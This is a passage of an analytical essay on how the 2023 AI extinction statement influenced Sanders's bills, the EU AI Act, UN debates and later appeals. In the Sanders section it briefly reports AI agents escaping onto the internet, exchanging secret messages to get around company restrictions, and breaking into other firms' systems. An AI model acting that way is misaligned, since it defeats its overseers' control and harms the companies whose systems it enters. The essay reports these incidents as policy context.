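Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has gone furthest. He relies heavily on warnings from scientists and executives, so his bills and speeches are a good place to look for the statement's later influence.

On 25 March 2026 he introduced a bill to halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI safe and share its profits. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) lists more than a dozen warnings in its findings, the part where sponsors explain why a law is needed. They include Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, a long quotation from the pause letter, and a later call, supported by Hinton and Bengio, to prohibit superintelligence. The findings do not include the one-sentence statement.

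Part of the reason may be how Sanders arranged the findings. He quoted the pause letter in a list of people who had called for regulation or a pause, and the statement's signers had called for neither. The statement would have fitted well in his separate list of warnings about catastrophic consequences, but he filled that list with individual remarks, mostly by billionaires and company heads and mostly about jobs. He did include a comparison with nuclear weapons, but it came from Elon Musk, who said in 2018 that AI was "far more dangerous than nukes".

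Sanders did not mention the statement in his Senate speech of 22 June either. In the Congressional Record (2026), he calls AI an existential threat and names Hinton among experts who fear it could escape human control. Most of the speech concerns jobs, privacy, children and public ownership of AI companies. He complained that Congress had not passed "one significant piece of legislation" on AI and blamed the industry's spending against candidates who favour regulation. This was slightly unfair, since a 2025 law requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. But that law addresses a present harm, and Congress had passed nothing comparable on extinction. According to Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world’s biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026), Sanders wrote a social media post that month dating the inaction from the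 2023 letter that Musk had signed, which was again the pause letter.

On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence everywhere.

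The summary contains no findings and does not mention the 2023 statement. The sponsors did not cite the statement in their announcement either, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. They instead cited recent acknowledgments by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had broken into other companies' systems. They also cited a recent incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

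The sponsors also quoted promises by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to stop development if their models became too dangerous, and accused the companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises. A broken promise is more useful to legislators than a signature on a general warning because it gives them something definite to enforce.

Sanders and Casar may have borrowed one phrase in the bill from a Biden executive order that Trump had revoked 20 months earlier. The bill defines superintelligence partly as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities matching or exceeding those of humans across a broad range of tasks. Biden's order used almost the same words to define the models that companies had to report.

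Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) criticized this definition, arguing that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The objection has some force, since a system would only have to match human performance, not greatly exceed it, to meet the definition. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", which is much closer to the danger the statement warned of but harder to test for.

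On 2 December Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in another Senate speech. *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quoted him as saying that leading experts warned AI could "potentially wipe out all of humanity". This is similar to the statement's warning, but Hinton and others had repeated the claim so often by then that Sanders could have taken it from many places. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) reported that he conceded the experts might be wrong but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". Sunak had used the same argument to support testing without new laws.

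Gioino (2026) pointed out in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* that only a president can formally declare a national emergency. The bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to bring it back in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses and he is due to lead a committee that can hold hearings.

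## How the European Union and the United Nations used the statement

European and UN leaders drew on the statement more openly than American ones did. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, paraphrased it in June 2023, two weeks after its release. On 13 September, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes the EU's laws, read it in full to the European Parliament. Both leaders used it mainly to support work already under way. The EU's negotiators, for example, had promised rules for the most capable models six weeks before the statement came out.

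### Von der Leyen's speech

Von der Leyen (2023), in *2023 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*, described AI's benefits, such as better healthcare and higher productivity, before telling members of the European Parliament not to underestimate "the very real threats". She then read out the statement, which she attributed to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts".

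She did not mention extinction again. She went on to say that AI was developing faster than even its makers had expected, so there was little time left to guide it. She wanted Europe to lead work on a global framework with three "pillars": guardrails, governance and guiding innovation.

Von der Leyen offered the AI Act as the guardrails. She had promised it before taking office in 2019, and the Commission had proposed it in 2021. She asked Parliament and the member states to adopt it as soon as possible. Mangin's *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative* reports that the next round of negotiations was less than three weeks away. A frightening quotation was therefore useful to her whether or not it had changed her mind.

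On governance, von der Leyen proposed a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It would report on AI's benefits as well as its risks. Guterres had already mentioned the climate panel as a possible model in July, and Sunak proposed a similar panel six weeks after von der Leyen did.

The third pillar had the least to do with extinction. Von der Leyen announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to AI start-ups to train models. Kimmo Koski, who coordinates the group that manages one of the machines, said in Science|Business' *Artificial intelligence start-ups to get easier access to EU supercomputers* (2023) that AI researchers could already use them. The offer gave small companies faster access, but Koski thought they had a greater need for help adapting their software. The aim was to get more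 companies building AI. The statement didn't rule that out, but a warning about extinction seems unlikely to have inspired it.

The quotation therefore supported one existing law, one fairly new idea and an extension of an industrial programme. It did affect the speech's tone. In *Our reaction to Ursula von der Leyen's State of the European Union* (2023), the technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE praised von der Leyen's plans to cut bureaucracy but objected to her "pessimistic portrayal of AI".

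### The AI Act as a test of influence

The AI Act is a better test of the statement's influence than the speech because it is binding and its main steps are dated. The Commission's original proposal regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few uses and set strict rules for high-risk ones, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15% of all applications. If other firms built a company's general-purpose model into their products, the company would have had few obligations beyond cooperating with them.

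*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) traced how this changed. The European Parliament and the Council both had to agree on the law. In the Council, the governments of the member states negotiate under a chair that rotates every six months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2021 | Slovenia, chairing the Council, explicitly excludes general-purpose AI |
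| June 2022 | France, now in the chair, adds a section on it |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council agrees to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose AI and leaves the details for later |
| April 2023 | Parliament's negotiators promise rules for foundation models |
| 11 May 2023 | Two parliamentary committees vote on a text that includes such rules |
| **30 May 2023** | **The Center for AI Safety publishes the statement** |
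| 14 June 2023 | The full Parliament adopts its position |
| 10 November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy refuse tighter rules for foundation models |
| 8 December 2023 | Parliament and the Council agree on the law, including a new category of "systemic risk" |

Twelve members of Parliament, including the two lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, made the April promise in an open letter (European Parliament, 2023). They wrote that they were "determined to provide" rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", because powerful AI had improved faster than policymakers expected. They shared some of the pause letter's concerns but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They also asked von der Leyen and Biden to convene a global summit on AI, which they did seven weeks before Sunak announced his.

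Agence Europe reported that the text for the May committee vote already included provisions on foundation models. The version that Parliament adopted in June required developers to identify and reduce foreseeable harms, including harms to health, safety, rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The statement appeared too late to explain why Parliament wanted these rules.

The systemic risk category is more likely to show the statement's influence, because it entered the law later. Under the December agreement, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how the model works. Developers whose models pose systemic risks must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though the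 developer can argue otherwise. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order and about half of what outside researchers estimated for GPT-4, so the EU's stricter duties would apply to models already on sale.

The agreed definition of systemic risk covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Extinction would qualify, but so would widespread false or discriminatory content. An explanatory passage cites international concern about deliberate misuse and loss of control. Its examples include easier weapons development, stronger cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, much the same dangers that Biden's officials had listed.

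Kutterer thought that "vigorous discussions about existential risks" had probably influenced this part of the law, along with pressure to finish on time and the example of the Digital Services Act. That law, adopted in October 2022, sets general duties for all online platforms and heavier ones for the largest, which must assess "systemic risks". The AI negotiators copied the two levels and the term. Kutterer traced the idea of a computing threshold to researchers on AI governance, and a prominent paper of July 2023 had suggested 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a simple test for dangerous abilities.

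If she is right, people worried about extreme risks helped shape the law. But she was describing a year of argument among research groups, AI companies and their critics, and the statement was only one event in it.

The lead negotiators gave other reasons. In September 2023, Tudorache told Axios that Parliament could not afford to leave these models unregulated "whether the big companies like it or not" (*An EU lawmaker reflects on a trip to Washington*). A month later, he said Parliament had added the rules because such models became important only after the 2021 proposal (Fleming-Jones, 2023, *EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). He did not mention the statement in either interview.

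In July 2023 a Fortune journalist asked Benifei whether he shared Sam Altman's fear of extinction. Benifei said that the existential risks "are there" and that people should neither underestimate them nor debate them too much. When pressed, he said, "Reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios." He said the law was about matters such as employment, the courts, democracy and people's rights (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*).

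Benifei had a reason to talk this way, since he was presenting the law to the public as protection in everyday life. But he was still describing the risks this way in 2025, when he and other former negotiators wrote to the Commission about the code of practice that experts were drafting to put the rules into effect. In their letter (Benifei, 2025), they described systemic risks as risks to "health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy" in present-day society.

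The opposition of France, Germany and Italy is also evidence against the statement having had a large effect. Bareis (2023) described how the three governments blocked stricter rules for "high-impact" models in November, more than five months after the statement and days after all three had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They wanted codes of conduct instead, while technology companies lobbied against the rules, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach prevailed in the end.

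Two lead negotiators cannot speak for everyone who worked on the law, and an official who drafted the passage on weapons and self-copying models may well have had the statement in mind. If the statement influenced the law, it most plausibly influenced that passage and the decision to single out the most capable models. The EU would almost certainly have regulated general-purpose models without the statement.

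### Guterres and the Security Council

At a press briefing about false information and hate speech online on 12 June 2023, Guterres said that scientists and experts had described AI as an existential threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war" (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity*). He did not name the statement, but *UN chief warns AI threat on par with nuclear war* (Massoud, 2023) connected his remarks to it. Guterres's paraphrase was stronger than the original, which only places AI "alongside" nuclear war, and it left out the original's mention of pandemics.

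He said that the world must take the warnings seriously, but he spent most of his remarks on the harm that digital technology was already doing, listing conflict, threats to democracy and damage to public health. Generative AI "must not distract us" from that harm, he said. The warning helped him draw attention to a plan about social media.

A reporter from the Associated Press then asked about "this letter signed by 350 of the top scientists", and whether the UN should bring world leaders together to discuss AI. Guterres replied he would support a summit that a member state had already announced, evidently Britain's. He said he would appoint a scientific advisory board within days and create a separate advisory body on AI after a UN summit in September. He also liked the idea of an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but said only member states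 could create one.

Guterres described these plans in response to the question, but he had probably made some of them earlier, since he was about to appoint the first board. He had other sources too, and mentioned in the same briefing (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*) that the head of OpenAI had recently met senior UN managers.

On 18 July the Security Council held its first debate on AI, with Britain in the chair. Guterres told members that the creators of generative AI "themselves have warned" of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". This was another, looser paraphrase, which could refer to the statement or to several other warnings from company heads. He also called the advisory body "a first step" towards a possible UN agency (Guterres, 2023, *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*).

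According to the record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), no other speaker clearly referred to the statement, and no speaker mentioned it by name. One of its signatories, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was an invited speaker. He said that both near-term and long-term AI carried "a risk of causing human extinction", and suggested that the Council set up a working group. The other invited speaker, Jack Clark of Anthropic, focused on misuse, unpredictable behaviour and the lack of standards for testing models.

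The governments were more cautious:

- Mozambique's minister said that countries should negotiate a treaty if "credible evidence" emerged that AI posed an existential risk, which implies that he had not yet seen any.
- Albania's ambassador called people who warned of a danger to civilisation "more alarmist".
- China's ambassador wanted humans to be able to "press the pause button at critical moments".
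- Brazil's ambassador thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter and preferred to discuss it in the General Assembly, where every country has a seat.
- Russia's ambassador doubted that the subject belonged in the Council at all and opposed any supranational body to oversee AI.

Seven weeks after the statement, AI was on the Council's agenda, but extinction was a small part of the discussion. Most of the speeches dealt with autonomous weapons, disinformation, cyberattacks, peacekeeping and the gap between rich and poor countries.

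The UN announced its advisory body on AI in October 2023, according to *Is the UN concerned about existential risk from AI?*, a short online explainer. In August 2025, the General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel, similar to what von der Leyen had proposed two years earlier. Neither body is good evidence of the statement's influence. Guterres had announced the advisory body without giving the statement as his reason, and Bengio's team had already produced a full international report on AI safety before countries approved the panel.

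### One sentence, several policies

Von der Leyen must have expected the European Parliament to take the warning of human extinction seriously when she read it aloud there. Doing so would have been much riskier in March 2023, when a question about everyone on Earth dying drew laughter at the White House. The organisers wanted to make the subject easier to discuss in public, and the speeches by von der Leyen, Guterres and Sunak are some of the best evidence that they succeeded.

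The speeches are much weaker evidence that the warning influenced decisions, because the three leaders used it to support different policies. Von der Leyen quoted it while urging Parliament to finish a law, and Sunak quoted it while declining to rush into one. Guterres used it to argue for a larger UN role. Each recommended roughly what their institution already favoured, so the warning cannot explain why they chose different policies.

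The statement could still have made EU and UN leaders act sooner or ask for more. In von der Leyen's case, the most likely example is her call for a scientific panel, since she had no existing programme for one. An early draft of her speech might show whether she added the panel or the quotation from the statement first, but no such draft seems to be public.

Guterres has continued to call for global governance of AI, though it is unclear whether he has referred to the statement again. Von der Leyen called for a global framework immediately after quoting the statement, but more than three years later governments have not agreed on one.

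## How the statement compares with appeals that asked for something specific

Sunak, von der Leyen and Guterres could each use the statement to support a different policy because its signatories had not asked for one. The organisers of three other prominent appeals asked for something specific. The pause letter of March 2023 was addressed to AI companies. In September 2025 campaigners asked governments to agree on "red lines" that AI must never cross, and a month later the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task. What happened to these requests gives some idea of what the Center for AI Safety gained and lost by leaving proposals out of its statement.

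### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute wanted the pause to start immediately, include every key company and be open to outside checks. It wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules strict enough to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The letter has 31,810 signatures, far more than the statement, but anyone could sign it. The text leaked onto social media early, and some people maliciously added false names, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Elon Musk and the head of Stability AI, a smaller company, signed the letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not.

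The letter's specific request for a pause drew objections that could not apply to the statement, which did not ask for one. Sam Altman said the letter lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause" and that an earlier version had wrongly claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to pause would solve the problem.

No leading company paused, and no government forced one to. But the 12 members of the European Parliament who promised rules for foundation models in April did respond to the letter. They said they agreed with its "core message", which they interpreted as a call for "significant political attention" to AI. Since the letter's main demand was a halt, they had in effect turned it into a general warning, much like the one that the Center for AI Safety published six weeks later. The members also proposed a summit and wanted American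 and European officials to plan it at the next Trade and Technology Council, the meeting in Sweden that the statement's organisers later chose for their release.

Dragoș Tudorache, who signed the reply, called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist", according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation, calls summit on emerging tech*. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, seemed satisfied with attention alone. He told reporters that a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation" (China Daily, 2023). No leading lab had stopped work in the nearly four weeks since the letter, so he had some reason to choose a goal the letter could still meet.

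The letter also contained a longer list of proposals that got less press: new regulators, tracking of very large computing facilities, labels for AI-generated content, independent audits, legal liability and public money for safety research. The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking In The Pause* developed these ideas in April and made seven recommendations, including measures against leaks of AI models.

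By early November, weaker versions of several of these ideas had appeared in the companies' White House commitments, Biden's executive order and Britain's plans for testing models. The letter may have had little to do with this, since other people were promoting similar measures at the same time. Still, officials who would not consider a pause were willing to consider less drastic proposals from the letter. Calling for a pause did not rule out a government role either. Ian Hogarth signed the letter three months before he took charge of Britain's taskforce.

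### The two appeals of 2025

The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a policy group, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2025. The signatories urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no developer or user of AI may cross, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 prominent people signed at first, including ten Nobel laureates, according to The Star's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025). The list later grew to more than 300 signatories, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

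The campaign set a deadline but did not decide what should be forbidden. Its organisers gave examples, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or building systems that copy themselves without permission, but endorsed none of them. They thought scientists and diplomats should work out the definitions together. The call was therefore more specific about what governments should do next than the May 2023 statement was, but no more specific about what they should forbid.

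That openness probably helped attract signatories. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed, though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. The Chinese developer Z.ai joined as a company. Dan Hendrycks also signed, as did Brando Benifei, the EU negotiator who had played down talk of extinction in 2023. The call does not mention extinction, and the dangers it lists include mass unemployment and human rights violations as well as engineered pandemics.

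The signatories publicly asked for a working agreement by the end of 2026, but under the organisers' detailed plan, it would be enough for countries to have started a UN resolution or opened treaty negotiations by then. In early December 2026, governments had not agreed on any red lines of this kind.

The organisers had made some progress on the groundwork. They reported contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries and six workshops in six months. Participants at every workshop named the same six areas of danger, including loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. However, the organisers overstate their support. They list Pope Francis among the leaders who backed binding international guardrails after the launch, but he had died five months before it.

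The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025, is the closest match to the 2023 statement in form. It is also one sentence long, and its preamble gives the same aim of creating "common knowledge", here of how many people "oppose a rush to superintelligence". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described it as building on earlier open letters, including the Center's own. Unlike the 2023 statement, it contains a demand, which is to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

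Many people signed the appeal even though it made a specific demand. AFP reported in *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) that more than 700 scientists, politicians and celebrities had signed at the launch. The institute then collected signatures from the public. Its pages give totals of 71,390 and 134,015, probably from different dates.

The demand affected who signed. The company heads who had signed in 2023 did not sign this time, while the new supporters included Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. A proposal can therefore attract people as well as put them off, and the new supporters had followings that few computer scientists have.

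Signatories still disagreed about what they had requested. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Tegmark as saying that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. In the same release, Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. The proposal does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would be enough. A legislator would have to answer both questions before writing a bill.

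Senator Sanders, who had cited the call in his data-centre bill, went further than its signatories in September 2026 by proposing a permanent ban. The signatories would lift theirs once their two conditions were met. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reported that his bill followed a series of incidents, including an attack on the AI company Hugging Face that began with an OpenAI test. The idea of a ban was already circulating when the incidents gave politicians a reason to propose one, much as Kingdon would expect.

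### What four cases can show

| Appeal | Request | Signatories | Did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign? | Officials who cited it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A halt of at least six months to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 31,810 researchers, executives and members of the public | No | 12 members of the European Parliament; Senator Sanders | No halt |
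| The statement, May 2023 | None | More than 350 at release, mostly professors and AI company staff | Yes, all three | Sunak and von der Leyen in full; Guterres in paraphrase | No request to adopt |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | An international agreement by the end of 2026 | More than 300 scientists, former leaders and other public figures | No | Apparently no head of government | No agreement by early December 2026 |
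| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | More than 700 public figures at launch, then tens of thousands of people | No | Senator Sanders | No prohibition |

None of the three specific appeals achieved its main request, so being specific was not enough. Leaders in office quoted the statement, which made no specific request. Sanders, who wanted to stop AI development, quoted the two appeals that asked for a halt or a ban.

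Four cases are too few to show that leaving out proposals made the statement more influential. The statement was also the only one that the three company heads signed, and Sunak may have quoted it for that reason rather than because it made no proposals. The two explanations are hard to separate, since the company heads would probably not have signed a request to stop their own work.

The dates also matter, because governments were much less receptive to talk of AI safety in the autumn of 2025 than in 2023. A warning that asked for nothing specific might have done no better in 2025 than the call for red lines did, and that call might have done much better in 2023. Governments have also had three and a half years to respond to the statement but only about 14 months to respond to the later appeals.

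The four cases are also not independent. The pause letter had prepared officials for the statement, and by the time the superintelligence appeal came out, its readers had probably already heard the extinction warning. Comparing the results separately leaves out the effect of earlier appeals on later ones.

### The Center's own proposals

Shortly before the statement came out, the Center for AI Safety sent its newsletter readers an account of how Bengio thought AI might threaten humanity. DW reported his recommendations, which included more safety research and, for the time being, forbidding AI systems from pursuing goals in the real world. The statement included neither the account nor the recommendations.

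The following week the Center released a one-page document, the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*. It supported three measures:

- Courts should be able to hold the developers of general-purpose AI liable for harm. A standard legal disclaimer should not let them pass all the responsibility to the businesses that use their models.
- Regulators should examine how companies build such models, including their choice of training data, and not only how customers use them.
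- People should be able to step in and override the decisions of high-risk AI systems.

The Center took the first two of these proposals from the AI Now Institute, which is better known for its work on present harms, and the third from the EU's draft AI Act. It argued that one set of rules could address both present harms and future dangers. Liability, for example, would help victims of biased or false output now, and would give companies a reason to think about safety before they built something more dangerous. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) likewise noted that researchers worried about present harms and those worried about extinction support many of the same policies.

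No official seems to have cited the document. The EU adopted versions of the second and third measures, but the timing rules out the Center as their source. Human oversight was already in the draft law that the Center quoted, and Parliament's rules on foundation models also came before the statement. The pause letter had already called for liability in March.

In Washington, the Center for AI Safety also worked through existing bills. Its paper *The Landscape of US AI Legislation* discussed a bill to give researchers outside industry access to computing power, and pointed out that the bill's test facilities could also be used to check AI for extreme risks. This was sensible for a small organisation, because a measure that already has sponsors is easier to support than a new one. But it meant that the sponsors' priorities determined which remedies were available.

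### What gets legislators' attention

The most relevant experiment predates ChatGPT. In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices an invitation to a webinar on AI. They randomly sent each office one of six messages. The messages contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or only a description of the think tank. Each type had two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics.

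Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, measured whether offices clicked on the links or signed up for the webinar and attended it. Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the plain description, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. The difference between expert information and stories was too small to show that stories worked better.

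The ethical version did as well as the economic one, regardless of party. Legislators were also more likely to respond in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and resources (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

This supports the case for a short warning, because legislators did not need technical information to become interested. However, the stories were more concrete than the statement; one was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition error. None of the emails was about extinction, and all of them offered a webinar. Clicking also takes only a second and does not commit a legislator to anything.

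Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, reports that Penn State researchers found policymakers engaged more with emails about substance use research when the sender described personal experience of substance use. If that carries over to AI, Hinton's account of leaving Google and changing his mind may have interested officials more than his name at the top of the list of signatories.

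Information about a particular bill can evidently move legislators to support it, but someone has to write the bill first. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 members of a southern state legislature on real bills, choosing four out of 16 at random for each member. The briefings raised co-sponsorship by 60% over the usual rate. They also reduced support for one bill that he had covered critically, so the members were responding to what they learned and not merely to the attention.

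An appeal's influence also depends on who makes it. In four experiments in two states between 2016 and 2018, legislators gave more weight to a nonpartisan member of the legislature's staff than to a professional lobbyist or a passionate member of the public. A campaign group that adds a detailed plan to its warning may therefore persuade fewer legislators than an official with the same plan.

Officials have said little in public about how much detail they wanted from the statement's organisers. They had chances to ask campaigners for more detail. An advocate named Akash held 50 to 70 meetings on AI risk with congressional staff in May and June 2023, which he described in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. Officials could also find detail in Jeff Alstott's licensing plan or, in Britain, in papers by their own civil servants.

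### How much detail a warning needs

People who favour a warning without specific proposals can argue that officials will not study a remedy for a problem they do not believe in. On this view, a short text gets the problem accepted, and people with more expertise can then work out the response. Britain's experience fits this argument well, because officials there settled practical questions about access to models that no open letter could have answered in advance.

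Specific details also go out of date. The pause letter defined dangerous systems as those more powerful than GPT-4, and many ordinary products now exceed that level. The extinction statement doesn't need a similar correction because it set no technical threshold.

The opposing argument is that a warning without a request lets officials agree and then do nothing. When John Kirby said that the White House was taking extinction "extremely seriously", he was already doing everything the signatories had asked for. A specific request gives campaigners a failure they can point to if it isn't met. Anyone could see by the end of September 2023 that the companies had not paused, and anyone will be able to check on 31 December 2026 whether governments have agreed on red lines.

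That is an advantage, but so far it has produced more evidence of inaction than action. A specific request can also end a consensus. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025) observed that early AI policymaking in the United States had appeared bipartisan, and examined what made it partisan. Politicians of both parties can support a priority, but they will want to argue about the drawbacks of a licence or a ban.

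ControlAI, a campaign group that works to prevent extinction from superintelligence, has tried both approaches with the British Parliament. Its adviser Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) describes the group's aim as building "common knowledge" of the risks, the phrase the statement's organisers had used. More than 110 British lawmakers have joined the group's coalition recognising superintelligence as a national security threat, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*.

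In 2026 some MPs went further and proposed an amendment to create binding powers to deal with catastrophic AI risk. It had 11 co-sponsors from three parties, including at least two members of the coalition, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Comparing these 11 with the coalition's 110 supporters exaggerates how much support the specific request lost, because the coalition is not limited to MPs and only MPs can sponsor amendments in the House of Commons. Many supporters may also have been willing to vote for the amendment without sponsoring it. But the 11 had sponsored a text that ministers would have to accept or reject. In November 2026 the government still had no power to halt a model's deployment.

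## The charge that the statement served the people who signed it

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gave up nothing by signing a statement that contained no request. Critics began asking the same day what the executives might gain from it. Some thought the warning advertised the power of the companies' products. Others expected it to lead to rules that only large firms could afford to follow. Still others believed an ideology and a few rich donors were behind it.

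Haydn Belfield's point that the many professors on the list had no company to protect is a strong but incomplete reply to all of these charges. A professor of machine learning may win grants and students when the field looks important, and signing did not oblige anyone to change their own research. The professors could also have been sincere and still useful to the companies. TheWrap's *AI Doomers Are Finally Getting Some Long Overdue Blowback* makes this milder charge, arguing that worried researchers may have reached their conclusions in good faith, but that companies with plenty to gain helped make them prominent.

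### Fear as advertising

In March 2023, two months before the statement, the technology columnist Brian Merchant argued that "apocalyptic doomsaying" suited the marketing strategy of someone in Sam Altman's position, as the Los Angeles Times recalled in *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR* (Wong, 2023), published in The Atlantic three days after the statement, gave the fullest version of this charge. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told Wong that the warning made the product "seem more powerful". An investor who believes that a technology could end civilisation may also believe that it could transform the economy. Bender also asked why people who thought AI so dangerous were still building it.

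In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop* that companies that believe their own warnings must stop work at once and lobby to make their rivals stop. Companies that don't believe them, he wrote, are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. He called it monstrous either to continue the work while believing the warnings or to issue them without believing them.

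The companies usually answer that less careful rivals would build the same technology without them, so they do more good by staying in the lead. Newport rejects this as an excuse. Continuing to build AI shows that the companies' leaders judged their own participation worthwhile, which they had strong financial reasons to do. It does not show that they were lying about the danger, because they could sincerely believe even a bad excuse.

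Most other large technology companies played down the risk of extinction, which suggests that talking about it was not good advertising. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips for advanced AI, said in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Nick Clegg, another Meta executive, compared the fears to an old moral panic about bicycles (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*).

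Altman's own record is harder to interpret. In early 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and had a product to sell, he wrote the warning about superhuman machine intelligence that Senator Blumenthal read out to him in 2023. By November 2023 he was saying that he did not think everyone would go extinct, and the only drawback he specified in a September 2024 essay on the future of AI was disruption to jobs. He might have dropped the warnings because he no longer needed fear to attract engineers and donors, because he had changed his mind, or because he had started to worry about regulators.

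Warnings can also cost a company sales. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. When the company released versions of it two months later, the Trump administration put them on an export-control list, citing national security, and Anthropic had to disable access temporarily. Newport suspects the original warning was partly a publicity stunt, and it did help Anthropic's reputation for caution. The warnings probably make AI look more powerful, but there is little evidence that the company heads signed the 2023 statement for that reason.

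### An ideology and its donors

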